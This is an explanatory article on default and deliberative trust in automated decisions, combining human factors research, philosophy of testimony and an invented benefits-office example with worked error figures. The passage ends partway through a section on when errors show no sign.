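# Default trust and deliberative trust in machines: when users accept automated decisions without scrutiny

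## Trust, reliance and automated decisions

An automated decision is a recommendation, alarm, classification or action that a machine produces and that a person may accept, change or stop. Examples include a collision warning in a cockpit, a program's finding that a claimant qualifies for housing support, and code that an AI assistant proposes to a programmer. People differ greatly in how they use their authority to overrule the machine. Someone with default trust has a settled disposition not to question its individual outputs. Someone with deliberative trust relies on it within limits, for reasons they could state, and is ready to check cases that fall outside those limits.

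Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Its classic cases include both too much trust and too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and did not take manual control as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* likewise failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Advice to trust machines less, which the accidents alone seem to support, would have been wrong for the paper mills.

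### Who acts, and who can stop it

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of underwater equipment, to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed the idea into a fuller model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to decide claims and now reviews a program's decisions has a different job, and may be better or worse at it than at the old one.

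Ten levels are more than most discussions of trust need. Four arrangements cover the ground:

- **The machine advises.** It produces a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person adopts it.
- **The machine warns.** A person does the work, and the machine gives a signal when it detects a problem. The person can rely on it by responding to the alarm, and also by taking silence to mean that all is well.
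- **The machine acts unless stopped.** It announces an action and carries it out after an interval if nobody objects.
- **The machine acts and reports.** The action is already complete when the person learns of it, so the person can only repair the result or switch the machine off.

In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when nobody responds. A recommendation lapses unless somebody adopts it, but an action that goes ahead unless somebody stops it needs no decision, so a supervisor who is too busy to review it accepts it by default.

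AI agents, programs that use a language model and other software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have revived interest in such scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user and illustrates each role with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

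A user acting as an *operator* plans the research and asks the agent for a summary or a search. A *collaborator* splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and asks for changes but may be unable to take over directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or reaches an action that needs a signature. An *observer* gets activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

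Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so they keep the model, tools and computer the same across all five versions. A developer can, for example, make a very capable agent ask permission before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five roles to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, with stricter governance at the higher levels.

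The approver's role causes the most trouble for trust, because it can leave a person only nominally in charge. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by disengaged users, and they add that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also suggest that more involvement is not always better, because a user who intervenes when the information is too complex for them to follow may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

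### A benefits office

An invented example makes the remaining distinctions clearer. In a benefits office, software checks each application against the rules and decides whether to pay. Each decision takes effect only when a benefits officer signs it off. The officer signs off 200 decisions a day, 4 of which are wrong.

The 4 wrong decisions appear on the screen in the same layout as the right ones, with the same citation of the rules and no indication that they might be wrong. The officer may know that the software errs in 2 per cent of cases, but she can find out which ones only by reading the files.

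### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves that individual vulnerable. "Agent" in this definition covers a machine as well as a person who acts on someone's behalf. All the parts are present in the benefits office. The officer's goal is to pay the right people, she is uncertain which decisions are wrong, and she answers for the ones she signs. (The fit is not perfect. Much of the vulnerability falls on the claimants, who have not agreed to trust anything.)

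Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Earlier writers had defined it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of putting oneself at risk. Lee and See sort these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance, which means acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it, is a behaviour in this framework.

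Distinguishing trust from reliance matters because other factors, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill, also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An officer who seriously doubts the software but faces a long queue may sign off on its decision anyway, and a definition that equated trust with signing would wrongly count her as trusting it.

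Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence of mismatches between trust and reliance in both directions. Many studies have found people who report trusting an AI system but do not use it. There is less evidence so far for the reverse pattern, but one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, suggests it. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either, so a questionnaire about trust would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

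Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves trust. Everett and colleagues separate *actual* trustworthiness from *perceived* trustworthiness, which is the impression people form from the cues they have, even if those are thin or irrelevant. An engineer can make the benefits software more accurate, but the officer may notice only the new version's cleaner layout. She might trust it more for that reason even if it had become less accurate.

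Some philosophers argue that trust requires a trustee who can be moved by good will or respond to a commitment. A machine can do neither, so they regard what people call trust in AI as mere reliance. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Everett and colleagues answer that even if this is right, it leaves open whether people *treat* AI systems as things they can trust. People apparently do, since participants in another preprint found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

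The objection has some force against loose talk of machines being loyal to their users, but it is weaker against the distinctions above. The benefits officer may or may not be disposed to accept the software's decisions without question, and that disposition differs from the act of signing, whether or not a philosopher would call it "trust".

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is how well a user's trust in a system matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". Both high and low trust can be well calibrated, as when a user is very confident in an excellent system or deeply suspicious of a bad one.

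The corresponding terms for behaviour are older. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for overreliance, which can show up as lapses in monitoring or as biased decisions, and *disuse* for the neglect or underuse of automation. Their third term, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard to the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever the machine does not cover. Lee and See describe misuse as unintentionally violating a critical assumption behind the automation, so the term does not imply bad intent.

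Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mostly to false alarms, and often to designers who overlooked how rare the hazard was. For example, suppose a fault is present in 1 hour out of every 1,000, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds in 1 of every 100 hours without one. Over 1,000 hours the operator hears about eleven alarms, and ten of them are false, even though the detector is right in 99 per cent of hours. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will also ignore the one alarm that signals a real fault.

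The same person can both misuse and disuse automation. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note that research had found human operators often doing both.

Calibration has limits as an ideal, partly because a user can arrive at the right level of trust by luck. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from philosophy between *well-grounded* trust, which fits the system's real performance, and *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence. Either can occur without the other. An officer's trust would be justified but not well-grounded if it rested on careful but forged performance reports.

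The larger limit is that trust calibrated to an average does not show whether a particular decision is right. Lee and See use the term *specificity* for how far trust tracks particular parts or functions of a system. A second benefits office might also have 4 errors in 200 decisions, but with all the errors among 20 claims from self-employed people. The software is right in 16 of those 20 cases, or 80 per cent, and in all of the other 180. An officer who trusts it "98 per cent" on every claim is calibrated overall, yet she trusts it too much on the self-employed and slightly too little on everyone else. If her trust were more specific, she would know to check the self-employed claims. In the original office no such pattern is visible, and even an officer with perfectly calibrated trust cannot pick out the 4 errors.

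### Four outcomes, and what an acceptance rate leaves out

When a person accepts or rejects an output that is either right or wrong, there are four possible results.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | A good decision stands | The error takes effect |
| **The person rejects it** | A good output goes to waste | The person catches the error |

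The table assumes that the machine produced an output. It leaves out the problem that a person misses because no alarm sounded.

An acceptance rate measures how often users accept suggestions, not whether they should have accepted them. Software companies can collect this figure more easily than any other, because a programming tool can log which suggestions a developer keeps. Baltes and colleagues found studies of AI coding assistants, some with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that treated a high acceptance rate as a measure of trust. They object that people also accept suggestions for other reasons, such as time pressure, and that many developers adopt these assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. They add that even if acceptance did measure trust, it would not show that the trust was appropriate.

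It also doesn't show whether anyone examined the decisions. We can compare four officers in the benefits office who each receive the same 200 decisions. We assume that rejecting a decision reverses it, so a refusal becomes a payment and a payment becomes a refusal.

| Officer | Acceptance rate | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 100% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
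| Reads every file, misses every error | 100% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Reads every file, finds every error | 98% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 4 decisions at random | 98% | 0.08 on average | 3.92 on average | 7.84 on average |

The last two officers have the same acceptance rate, but one leaves no errors and the other leaves nearly twice as many as the software made.

In general, let *N* be the number of outputs, *W* the number that are wrong, *R* the number the officer rejects, and *k* the number of rejected outputs that were wrong. The acceptance rate is (*N* − *R*)/*N*, which does not depend on *k*. The officer lets through *W* − *k* errors and wrongly rejects *R* − *k* correct outputs, leaving *W* + *R* − 2*k* wrong decisions. With 4 errors and 4 rejections, this total is 8 − 2*k*, which can range from 0 to 8 while the acceptance rate stays at 98 per cent.

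Her reversals therefore improve on the software only if more than half of them correct real errors. If she picked at random, she would expect *k* to be *RW*/*N*, or 0.08, which is one error caught every twelve or thirteen working days. Mistaken rejections do less harm if each rejected decision goes to a colleague who settles it correctly. A mistaken rejection then takes the colleague's time and delays the claimant, but it creates no new error.

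The first two officers' rows agree in every column, although one never opens a file and the other reads them all. Even a full count of the four outcomes, which an office could compile only by establishing the right answer in every case, would therefore not show which officer was scrutinizing the decisions. Someone would have to check whether each officer opened the file before signing and what she compared it with.

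## What separates default trust from deliberative trust

Suppose two officers in the benefits office both sign a decision without opening the file. One has never wondered whether the software is reliable. The other went through last year's appeals, found that the software almost never errs on routine renewals, and decided to open files only for other claims. On a day when every claim is a routine renewal, they behave identically. If an unusual claim came in, the second officer would open the file and the first would not. They would also give different answers if a colleague asked why they had signed.

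An officer who never wonders whether her software is right has default trust. Her disposition not to question it is settled, meaning that it lasts from one output to the next, so approving a single output unread on a busy afternoon does not amount to default trust. The disposition is also about particular outputs rather than the machine in general, because people can hold strong opinions about a machine's faults and never apply them to the output in front of them.

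The officer who studied the appeals has deliberative trust because she could state her reasons for trusting the software and the limits of those reasons. Her trust is still deliberative when she signs forty renewals without thinking about the software, as long as a different kind of claim would make her stop.

Researchers use several names for these attitudes, and the terms do not match exactly. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes something very close to default trust. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) uses "simple trust" for relying on something without collecting more information about it, and "reflective trust" for believing that it deserves such reliance. Some medical ethicists define trust as giving an AI system discretion over a question such as a diagnosis. Psychologists usually use "dispositional trust" or "propensity to trust"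 for something different, a person's general tendency to trust machines.

### An attitude of not questioning

Nguyen defines trusting something to do its job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Nguyen models this attitude on the philosopher Richard Holton's work on willpower. Holton analyses a resolution as a pair of intentions. Someone who resolves to run every morning intends to run, and also intends not to reconsider when they would rather stay in a warm bed.

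In Nguyen's account, trust has a similar pair of layers, but they are dispositions rather than intentions. The first-order disposition is to accept immediately that the thing will do its job. The second-order disposition is to deflect questions about that acceptance. In the benefits office, the first-order disposition leads an officer to treat the word "pay" on the screen as settling the claim. If she then notices something slightly odd, such as an address in an unusual format, the second-order disposition leads her to let it pass without asking whether the software misread the form.

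A person who trusts a machine by default accepts its decisions without weighing the evidence. If something did make her open a file, she might read it quite fairly, without discounting the evidence against the machine.

The attitude is also defeasible, meaning a strong enough reason can override it. Nguyen gives the example of trusting a friend about film trivia. If Nguyen found good reason to think the friend was wrong about the cast of one film, Nguyen would question that claim but still accept the friend's others. The trust ends only when ordinary considerations start to make Nguyen question any of the friend's claims. Both dispositions come in degrees, so one officer may ignore a misspelt name, while another would need to see a payment ten times the usual size before questioning a decision. They also usually cover only some functions of the thing trusted. People who trust a doctor's medical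 advice need not trust that doctor to play jazz.

A person can have general doubts about something and still trust it by default. Nguyen imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how memory fails and admits that her own is fallible. She still trusts her memory, because she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast or a doctor's appointment. Likewise, a benefits officer could give a lecture on the errors of automated systems and sign two hundred automated decisions the same day without reading them.

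Nguyen also describes losing trust in other drivers after a head-on collision on a country road. Nguyen still thought the average driver was as reliable as before and relied on other drivers just as much, but could no longer stop thinking about what they might do. Trust must therefore involve more than an estimate of reliability.

This account allows three states: trust, distrust and a neutral state that Nguyen, following the philosopher Katherine Hawley, calls "non-trust". People trust the pavement without thinking about it, and they distrust icy ground and worry about each step. On an average hiking path, they may have no settled attitude and just react to bumps. A new officer might be in this neutral state during her first week. She signs some files unread, but any remark from a colleague makes her open one. She does not yet have default trust because she does not yet resist questions.

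Nguyen is confident that unquestioning trust exists but "far more modest" about the two-layer analysis. The second layer seems worth keeping, because an account of default trust without it would not easily distinguish the new officer from a colleague who has spent ten years signing without reading.

### Relying without control

Ferrario and colleagues build their account around *control*, by which they mean generating or processing further information about whether something is reliable. A person has simple trust in a system if she is willing to rely on it for some action that serves her goal, and plans to do so without control. She needs no belief about the system's merits. Reflective trust is a belief that the system is trustworthy, meaning that its properties give her good reason to rely on it without control. The belief can be false, and she can hold it with more or less confidence. Ferrario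 and colleagues call the combination of simple and reflective trust *paradigmatic* trust.

A person can also judge something trustworthy without being able to stop checking it, or rely on it unchecked without having made that judgment. Ferrario and colleagues describe a data scientist, Diana, who helps to build a prediction system for a company. She understands how the system works, so she has paradigmatic trust in its predictions. She also relies on it to serve the company's business goals, but she does not know enough to assess those goals, so there she may have only simple trust. Ferrario and colleagues also imagine two co-workers whose countries were once at war. Each concludes from experience that the other is trustworthy, but neither can stop checking. Similarly, Nguyen's beginner climber has learned that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but halfway up the wall she still cannot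 stop worrying.

Paradigmatic trust differs from deliberative trust. A person with paradigmatic trust thinks well of the system and has stopped collecting information about it. Ferrario and colleagues explicitly allow that she may have checked thoroughly in the past, but their definition doesn't require her to be ready to start again. An officer can therefore have paradigmatic trust and default trust at once.

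An officer who thinks the software is good but still opens some files is harder to place in their scheme. If we treat all her claims as one task, she believes the software is trustworthy but is unwilling to rely on it without control, which puts her with the suspicious co-workers. That seems unfair, because she has reasons for her checks. However, Ferrario and colleagues tie trust to a particular action, goal and context, so she could have paradigmatic trust in decisions about renewals and no trust in decisions about the self-employed. Deliberative trust would then consist of several such attitudes, with boundaries she could describe, plus a readiness to notice when a claim has crossed one. Ferrario and colleagues have no term for that readiness.

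### Past examination and present openness

It helps to distinguish whether a person ever examined her trust from whether particular outputs are open to question now. An output is open to question if an ordinary reason for doubt would lead her to check it, even if she is not questioning it at the moment. Nguyen warns against confusing how somebody came to trust a rope with what trusting it consists in. A climber may decide to trust a rope because it has held her many times, and in doing so she decides to stop questioning it.

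| | Outputs closed to question now | Outputs open to question now |
|---|---|---|
| **She never examined the trust** | A toddler eating what his parent gives him | A walker testing muddy ground |
| **She examined the trust** | A doctor who once read a validation study and no longer checks | An experienced climber who inspects her rope |

The toddler is Nguyen's own son, who eats whatever Nguyen hands him. He has no reasons for accepting it and has never considered the matter. His trust in his parent looks as clear as any, but he is probably too young to have beliefs about someone's good will or commitments, so theories that define trust as such a belief have trouble explaining it. An employee who joins an office where software has always made the decisions may be in much the same position, although she could form a view if prompted.

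A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes examines the ground before each step. She relies on the ground because there is nowhere else to step, but Nguyen denies that she trusts it. She doesn't have deliberative trust either, because she tests the footing everywhere. If she learned that the strip beside the hedge was firm and began to walk there without checking, she would be starting to develop deliberative trust.

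Some years ago, a hypothetical doctor carefully read a study of a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. She concluded that the program was accurate and has accepted every reading since. Her trust began with deliberation and has become default trust. If the manufacturer then retrains the program, or her hospital begins to admit patients much younger than those in the study, her original reasons no longer justify accepting the readings, and nothing in her routine would alert her to the change. The risk is greater with systems that learn because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, developers retrain them and the same person may then receive a different result at a different time.

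The climber is the hardest case to classify. Nguyen describes an experienced climber who doesn't think about her rope's reliability while she climbs, which frees her attention for the route. Climbers can train themselves to do this. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them fall repeatedly from just above their last anchor point until they are bored, then climb a little higher and do the same. On this description, the climber belongs in the same cell as the doctor.

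But Nguyen also notes that climbers need to decide whether to trust an old rope, given its history of use and abuse. Suppose our climber runs the rope through her hands before every climb and retires it if she finds a cut. Halfway up the wall she thinks about the rope no more than the doctor thinks about the program, but she would reconsider her trust if she noticed damage, so the table lists it as open. People who are equally free of doubt at a given moment can still differ in what would make them doubt.

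Ilgner's exercise also suggests how deliberative trust could turn into default trust without anyone deciding it should. Each successful fall adds evidence that the rope is safe and also makes the climber less inclined to think about it. Years of correct readings might affect the doctor in the same way. If she then missed failures she needed to watch for, human factors researchers would call it automation complacency.

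### Fast thinking, general optimism and lack of choice

Default trust differs from quick, intuitive thinking, though the two are easy to confuse. Lee and See distinguish analytic, analogical and affective processes by which people come to trust automation. In an analytic process, a person reasons from evidence about how the machine performs. In an analogical process, she carries over trust from something else, such as the maker's reputation or a certificate. In an affective process, she responds to how it feels to deal with the machine.

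Any of these processes can lead to default trust. The doctor came to trust by default through slow analysis, when she worked through a validation study. Quick feelings can also support deliberative trust. An officer who has read hundreds of appeals may feel uneasy about a claim before she can say why, and open the file because of it. It is therefore hard to tell from the speed of a single decision which kind of trust is behind it.

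A general *propensity to trust* machines also differs from default trust in a particular machine. Questionnaires that measure this propensity commonly ask people whether they usually trust machines until they have a reason not to. In an online study with 669 participants, *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) compared the propensity to trust automated technology with the propensity to trust other people and derived a short scale for the former.

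The questionnaire item sounds like a description of default trust, but someone with deliberative trust could sincerely agree with it too. She also accepts outputs until she has a reason not to, and the item does not measure how good a reason she would need or whether she would notice one. The item is also about machines in general, and a person's trust in a particular program may be different. Someone who likes technology may watch one program closely because she has seen it fail, while a lifelong sceptic may sign everything a familiar program produces because she has never had a problem with it.

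Finally, some people do not check because they can't. Ferrario and colleagues list time pressure and barriers of language and culture among the causes of reliance without control. Their example is a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to his hotel because he doesn't speak the local language. They count this as simple trust. It need not be default trust, since he might have asked questions if he had spoken the language. The same goes for an officer whose manager forbids her to reverse decisions.

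One way to find out is for the manager to halve the officer's queue. If she then begins to open files, lack of time was the better explanation for her unread signatures. If she still signs everything unread, default trust becomes more likely. But she may have acquired that trust during the years when she had no time to read the files, so the result would show her attitude now, not the one she started with.

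### Evidence from behaviour

Asking people whether they question a machine can prompt them to start questioning it. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Simpson, suggests that trust is so much a part of the background that people tend to notice it only when something threatens it. An interviewer who asks an officer whether she trusts the software may lead her to deliberate about it for the first time, and her answer may then show more reflection than she applied when signing decisions earlier that day.

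Behaviour is better evidence, especially whether an officer checks more often when an error would do more harm, when a case is unfamiliar, and when there are signs that something has gone wrong.

Suppose that 20 of the day's 200 decisions carry a note that the software could not read one of the claimant's documents. Two officers each check 20 decisions, or 10 per cent of the total, by opening the files. The first checks 2 of the 20 decisions with a note and 18 of the 180 without one, which is 10 per cent of each group. The second checks 15 of the 20 with a note, or 75 per cent, and 5 of the 180 without one, or just under 3 per cent. Only the second officer checks more often when there is a warning.

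The first officer may not have default trust. She may be choosing files at random to estimate how often the software errs, which is a reasonable way to audit it. We would need to see how she uses the estimate. If she opens more files after a week with many errors, her trust responds to evidence about the system as a whole, although she ignores evidence about individual claims. If she keeps opening 20 files whatever she finds, the audit doesn't affect her trust.

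The second officer's pattern also has more than one possible explanation. Her manager may have told her to open most of the files with a note, and she might follow that instruction without any view of her own about when the software fails. A better test is whether she responds to a sign of error that the instruction does not mention, such as a date of birth that makes a claimant 140 years old. If she opens that file, she is using her own judgement about what the software might have got wrong.

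These tests also work only when the officer has something to respond to, such as a sign of error or a difference in stakes. In the office where all 4 wrong decisions look exactly like the right ones, letting all 4 through does not show that an officer is careless. An observer could still see whether she takes more care over a decision that would leave a family without rent money than over one worth a few pounds.

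### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The objection that people merely rely on machines draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Suppose a colleague passes your door every day at five to twelve, and you use this as your signal to leave for class. If she stays home one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint against her. If she had promised to knock and forgot, you could feel betrayed.

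Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, quotes two philosophers on whether machines can be trusted. Karen Jones wrote, "One can only trust things that have wills." Holton contrasted the betrayal we feel when someone breaks our trust with the disappointment we feel when a machine fails.

Nickel thinks that trust in a bridge cannot be explained entirely as trust in its builders, a common reply. A driver who turns the key in her Honda relies on the ignition to fire, not on the company's employees, who do not cause it to fire that morning. Nickel argues that she can trust something to perform in a certain way only if she, or someone she cares about, could rely on it to do so, so the thing she trusts must be the car. Nguyen similarly argues that a climber who wonders whether her old rope will hold is thinking about its wear, not the manufacturer's intentions.

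Nickel holds that a person trusts an artefact when she thinks it is worth relying on and that she is entitled to its performance. When she presses "save", for example, she thinks the computer is *supposed* to keep her document. Nickel uses anger to show that this attitude is more than a prediction. A failed prediction by itself should lead only to surprise and a revised estimate. If I bet on heads and the coin lands tails, I have no reason to be angry with the coin. But people do get angry at a computer that will not print a dissertation chapter, and Nickel argues that their anger makes sense only if they thought the computer ought to work.

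Nguyen even defends the word "betrayal". Survivors of earthquakes have described the ground as betraying them, and people feel betrayed by a failing memory, which has no will and made no promises. Nguyen argues that we make some things part of how we think and act, and react sharply when they stop working as parts of us, whereas a collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying.

These arguments make it plausible that people's attitude to a machine is sometimes more than a prediction of how it will perform. They do not show that this attitude is the same as trust in a friend, and Nguyen does not claim that it is. The evidence from language is weaker than the evidence from attention because, as Nguyen concedes, talk of betrayal by the ground might be metaphorical. The difference between walking while thinking of other things and testing every step does not depend on how we describe it.

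*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) treats the dispute as partly a choice about which concept of trust would serve us best. The choice affects how we classify cases. The people of Königsberg reportedly relied on Immanuel Kant's daily walk because he was so punctual. On a view like Nguyen's, they trusted him once their reliance became unthinking, whereas on Baier's view they did not trust him at all.

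Viehoff argues that either concept would do if everybody shared it and knew what they meant, but in practice people do not. A concept that applies only to persons would also make it harder to say that we *distrust* a machine. In contrast, *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes critics' worry that talk of trust makes AI systems seem too human and lends itself to "ethics washing", in which companies use ethical language as a cover.

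Readers who agree with the critics can use the terms "default reliance" and "deliberative reliance" instead. The critics' worry about responsibility still matters with these terms, however. A claimant who loses her rent money to a software error has a complaint against the people who built, bought and approved the system. Viehoff describes a later proposal by Nickel that accounts for this, in which users expect the system to serve its purpose but blame the designer for its failures.

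### Whether trust survives questioning

The opposite worry is that deliberative trust is not really trust. Nguyen holds that active investigation is a sign that trust is missing. The novice who keeps testing the rope and telling herself to trust it is still learning to do so. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about a user who checks every one of an AI system's recommendations against current medical guidelines. If trust means giving the system discretion, she does not trust it, because she has not handed over any judgement to it.

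That seems right about her, but she does not have deliberative trust either. The officer who opened 15 of the 20 decisions with a note left 180 of the day's 200 decisions unopened. Any errors in those took effect under her signature. She gave the software discretion over those decisions and made herself vulnerable to its mistakes in them, which is enough for trust on the discretionary definition.

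People may also sometimes trust and monitor at the same time. Viehoff reports that the philosopher Gordon has described people who seem to trust someone while monitoring whether that person complies. For instance, a parent may trust a teenager with the car and still ask for a message on arrival. Viehoff does not insist that Gordon's cases count as trust, and people with Nguyen's intuitions could call the parent's attitude supervised reliance. Intuitions about the word "trust" are unlikely to settle which description is right.

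A more difficult objection is that the officer just has default trust in a narrower set of outputs. Within her limits she signs without questioning, and Nguyen's unquestioning attitude has limits as well, because it usually covers only certain functions and gives way to strong reasons. The two attitudes do shade into each other here, and some real users will be impossible to classify. (How readily a user should stop accepting outputs when signs of error appear is a matter of what philosophers call epistemic vigilance.)

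The remaining difference is in what makes a user start checking decisions they used to accept. An officer with deliberative trust signs the software's renewal decisions unread because last year's appeals showed few errors among them. If she hears that the supplier has replaced the part of the software that handles renewals, she no longer has that reason, and she will check some renewals even though nothing on the screen looks wrong. A colleague with default trust might hear the same news and agree that new software often has faults, but she would probably keep signing renewals unread until a decision was strange enough to stop her.

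## Can accepting a machine's output without checking be justified?

A traveller who asks a stranger for directions usually believes the answer without checking it, and hardly anyone would call her careless. Philosophers disagree about why her belief is reasonable. Their disagreement matters for the benefits officer because only some of the reasons for believing a stranger apply to software.

### Taking someone's word for it

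The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that nature gives people two matching tendencies, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others tell them. Children believe everything at first and learn from experience whom to doubt. On Reid's view, people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it.

Tyler Burge gave this position its best-known modern form in 1993. According to his acceptance principle, a person is entitled to accept something that she understands and that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational mind and rational minds normally aim at the truth. A person has this entitlement even if she has never thought about it and could not explain it.

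Elizabeth Fricker replied a year later that such a principle permits gullibility. She thinks a hearer must monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. This monitoring can be automatic, as long as the hearer would have noticed the signs if there had been any.

In most conversations the two views give the same result, since under both a hearer may believe most of what she hears but should stop when something seems wrong. They differ about a hearer who would not notice that something was wrong. Under Burge's principle she is still entitled to believe what she hears, while Fricker thinks her belief is unjustified even if it is true. An officer with default trust, who lets small oddities pass without asking about them, is such a hearer.

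### The argument for a default with machines

We can set out the case for extending the default to machines as follows:

1. People have too little time and attention to check everything they rely on.
2. Some sources are reliable enough to rely on.
3. If a source is reliable enough and there is no sign of error, it is reasonable to accept what it delivers without checking.
4. Some machines are reliable enough sources.
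5. So, if there is no sign of error, it is reasonable to accept what those machines produce without checking.

Nguyen bases much of the case for unquestioning trust on the fact that time and attention are limited. This can excuse a user for not checking a decision, but any reason to think the decision is right has to come from the reliability of its source. If a sailor has time to inspect only half of a ship's lifeboats, she has a good excuse for not inspecting the rest, but her lack of time is no reason to think that they float. Similarly, a long queue explains why an officer must leave some files closed, but it gives her no reason to think that the decisions in them are right.

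How reliable a source needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort a check would take. An unreliable source can also look just like a reliable one. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. They understood what she told them and had no reason to doubt it, so Burge's principle would seem to apply to them, but that would not make her a reliable source.

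 They were blameless, but the argument for machines needs more than blameless users. It needs machines that really are reliable.

### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Burge's reasoning starts from rational minds, so it covers the officer's software only if the output counts as testimony, meaning something a speaker tells a hearer. If the output is more like a thermometer reading, nobody has told the officer anything, and she needs another reason to accept it.

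The output looks like testimony. The officer understands "This claimant's savings exceed the limit" just as she would a note from a colleague. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) models AI systems as testifiers because in many situations they can act much like human experts and advisers. On this model, choosing between AI systems is much like choosing between rival experts.

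However, a colleague who writes a note vouches for it. The officer can ask how she knows, and can blame her if she made it up. Nobody vouched for the sentence on the screen in this way. People wrote the rule about savings and the program, but nobody judged that this claimant had too much money. In this respect the output is closer to a thermometer reading, even though it comes in words.

If the officer treats the output as a reading, she loses the entitlement that Burge gives to hearers, so she needs some positive reason to think that the software works. That reason can be ordinary. People accept the reading on a kitchen thermometer because such thermometers have mostly worked in the past. But she no longer has to consider whether the source is sincere, which is half of what Fricker's hearer monitors.

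A default entitlement to accept a machine's output would also cause trouble when a person contradicts the machine. Durán and Pozzi describe NarxCare, whose algorithms are widely used in the United States to score a patient's risk of misusing pain medication. A doctor who accepts a high score may disbelieve a patient who says she needs the drug. If the doctor is entitled to accept both the score and the patient's word by default, the two entitlements cancel out. The doctor then needs a reason to prefer one, and being used to the score is not such a reason.

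### Who answers for the output

Perhaps the people behind the software can vouch for its decisions, even if the software cannot. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's phrase "epistemically engineered environments" fits a hospital laboratory, where technicians calibrate the blood analyser and run test samples through it. A doctor who accepts the result on her screen without checking it relies on checks that other people have made and must answer for. According to Nguyen, Goldberg suggests that when an artefact fails us, we really feel betrayed by its makers.

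This seems a better basis for unchecked acceptance than an analogy with conversation, but it works only when the makers can answer for what the machine does. Nguyen objects that people have built some machine-learning systems they do not understand. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, finds a similar problem in research. Philosophers of science largely agree that scientists need to trust one another when they rely on work they cannot assess, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. When an essential step relies on an opaque AI application, it is unclear whom they could hold accountable for it.

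The objection is weaker than it appears, because a supplier can answer for how often a system errs without understanding how it reaches each result. Drug companies, for example, test medicines whose mechanism they do not fully understand. But the supplier must test the system and repeat the tests when it changes.

Each party may also assume that another has done the checking. The supplier of the benefits software might release it after light testing, expecting officers to review every decision. The officers might sign decisions unread, assuming that the supplier tested the software thoroughly. Each assumption sounds reasonable, but together they mean that nobody checks the decisions made about claimants. So an officer who relies on other people's checks needs some evidence that those checks take place.

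### When errors show no sign

According to the argument, a user may accept an output without checking it if there is no sign of error. The more often errors produce signs, the more strongly the absence of signs suggests that the output is correct.

Suppose that 4 of 200 decisions are wrong, and that 3 of these 4 contain something odd, such as a monthly rent of £9,000 for a single room. Suppose also that 10 of the 196 correct decisions contain something just as odd. The other 187 decisions look normal, and only 1 of them is wrong. An officer who accepts a normal-looking decision therefore has about a 0.5 per cent chance of accepting a wrong one, compared with 2 per cent for decisions in general.

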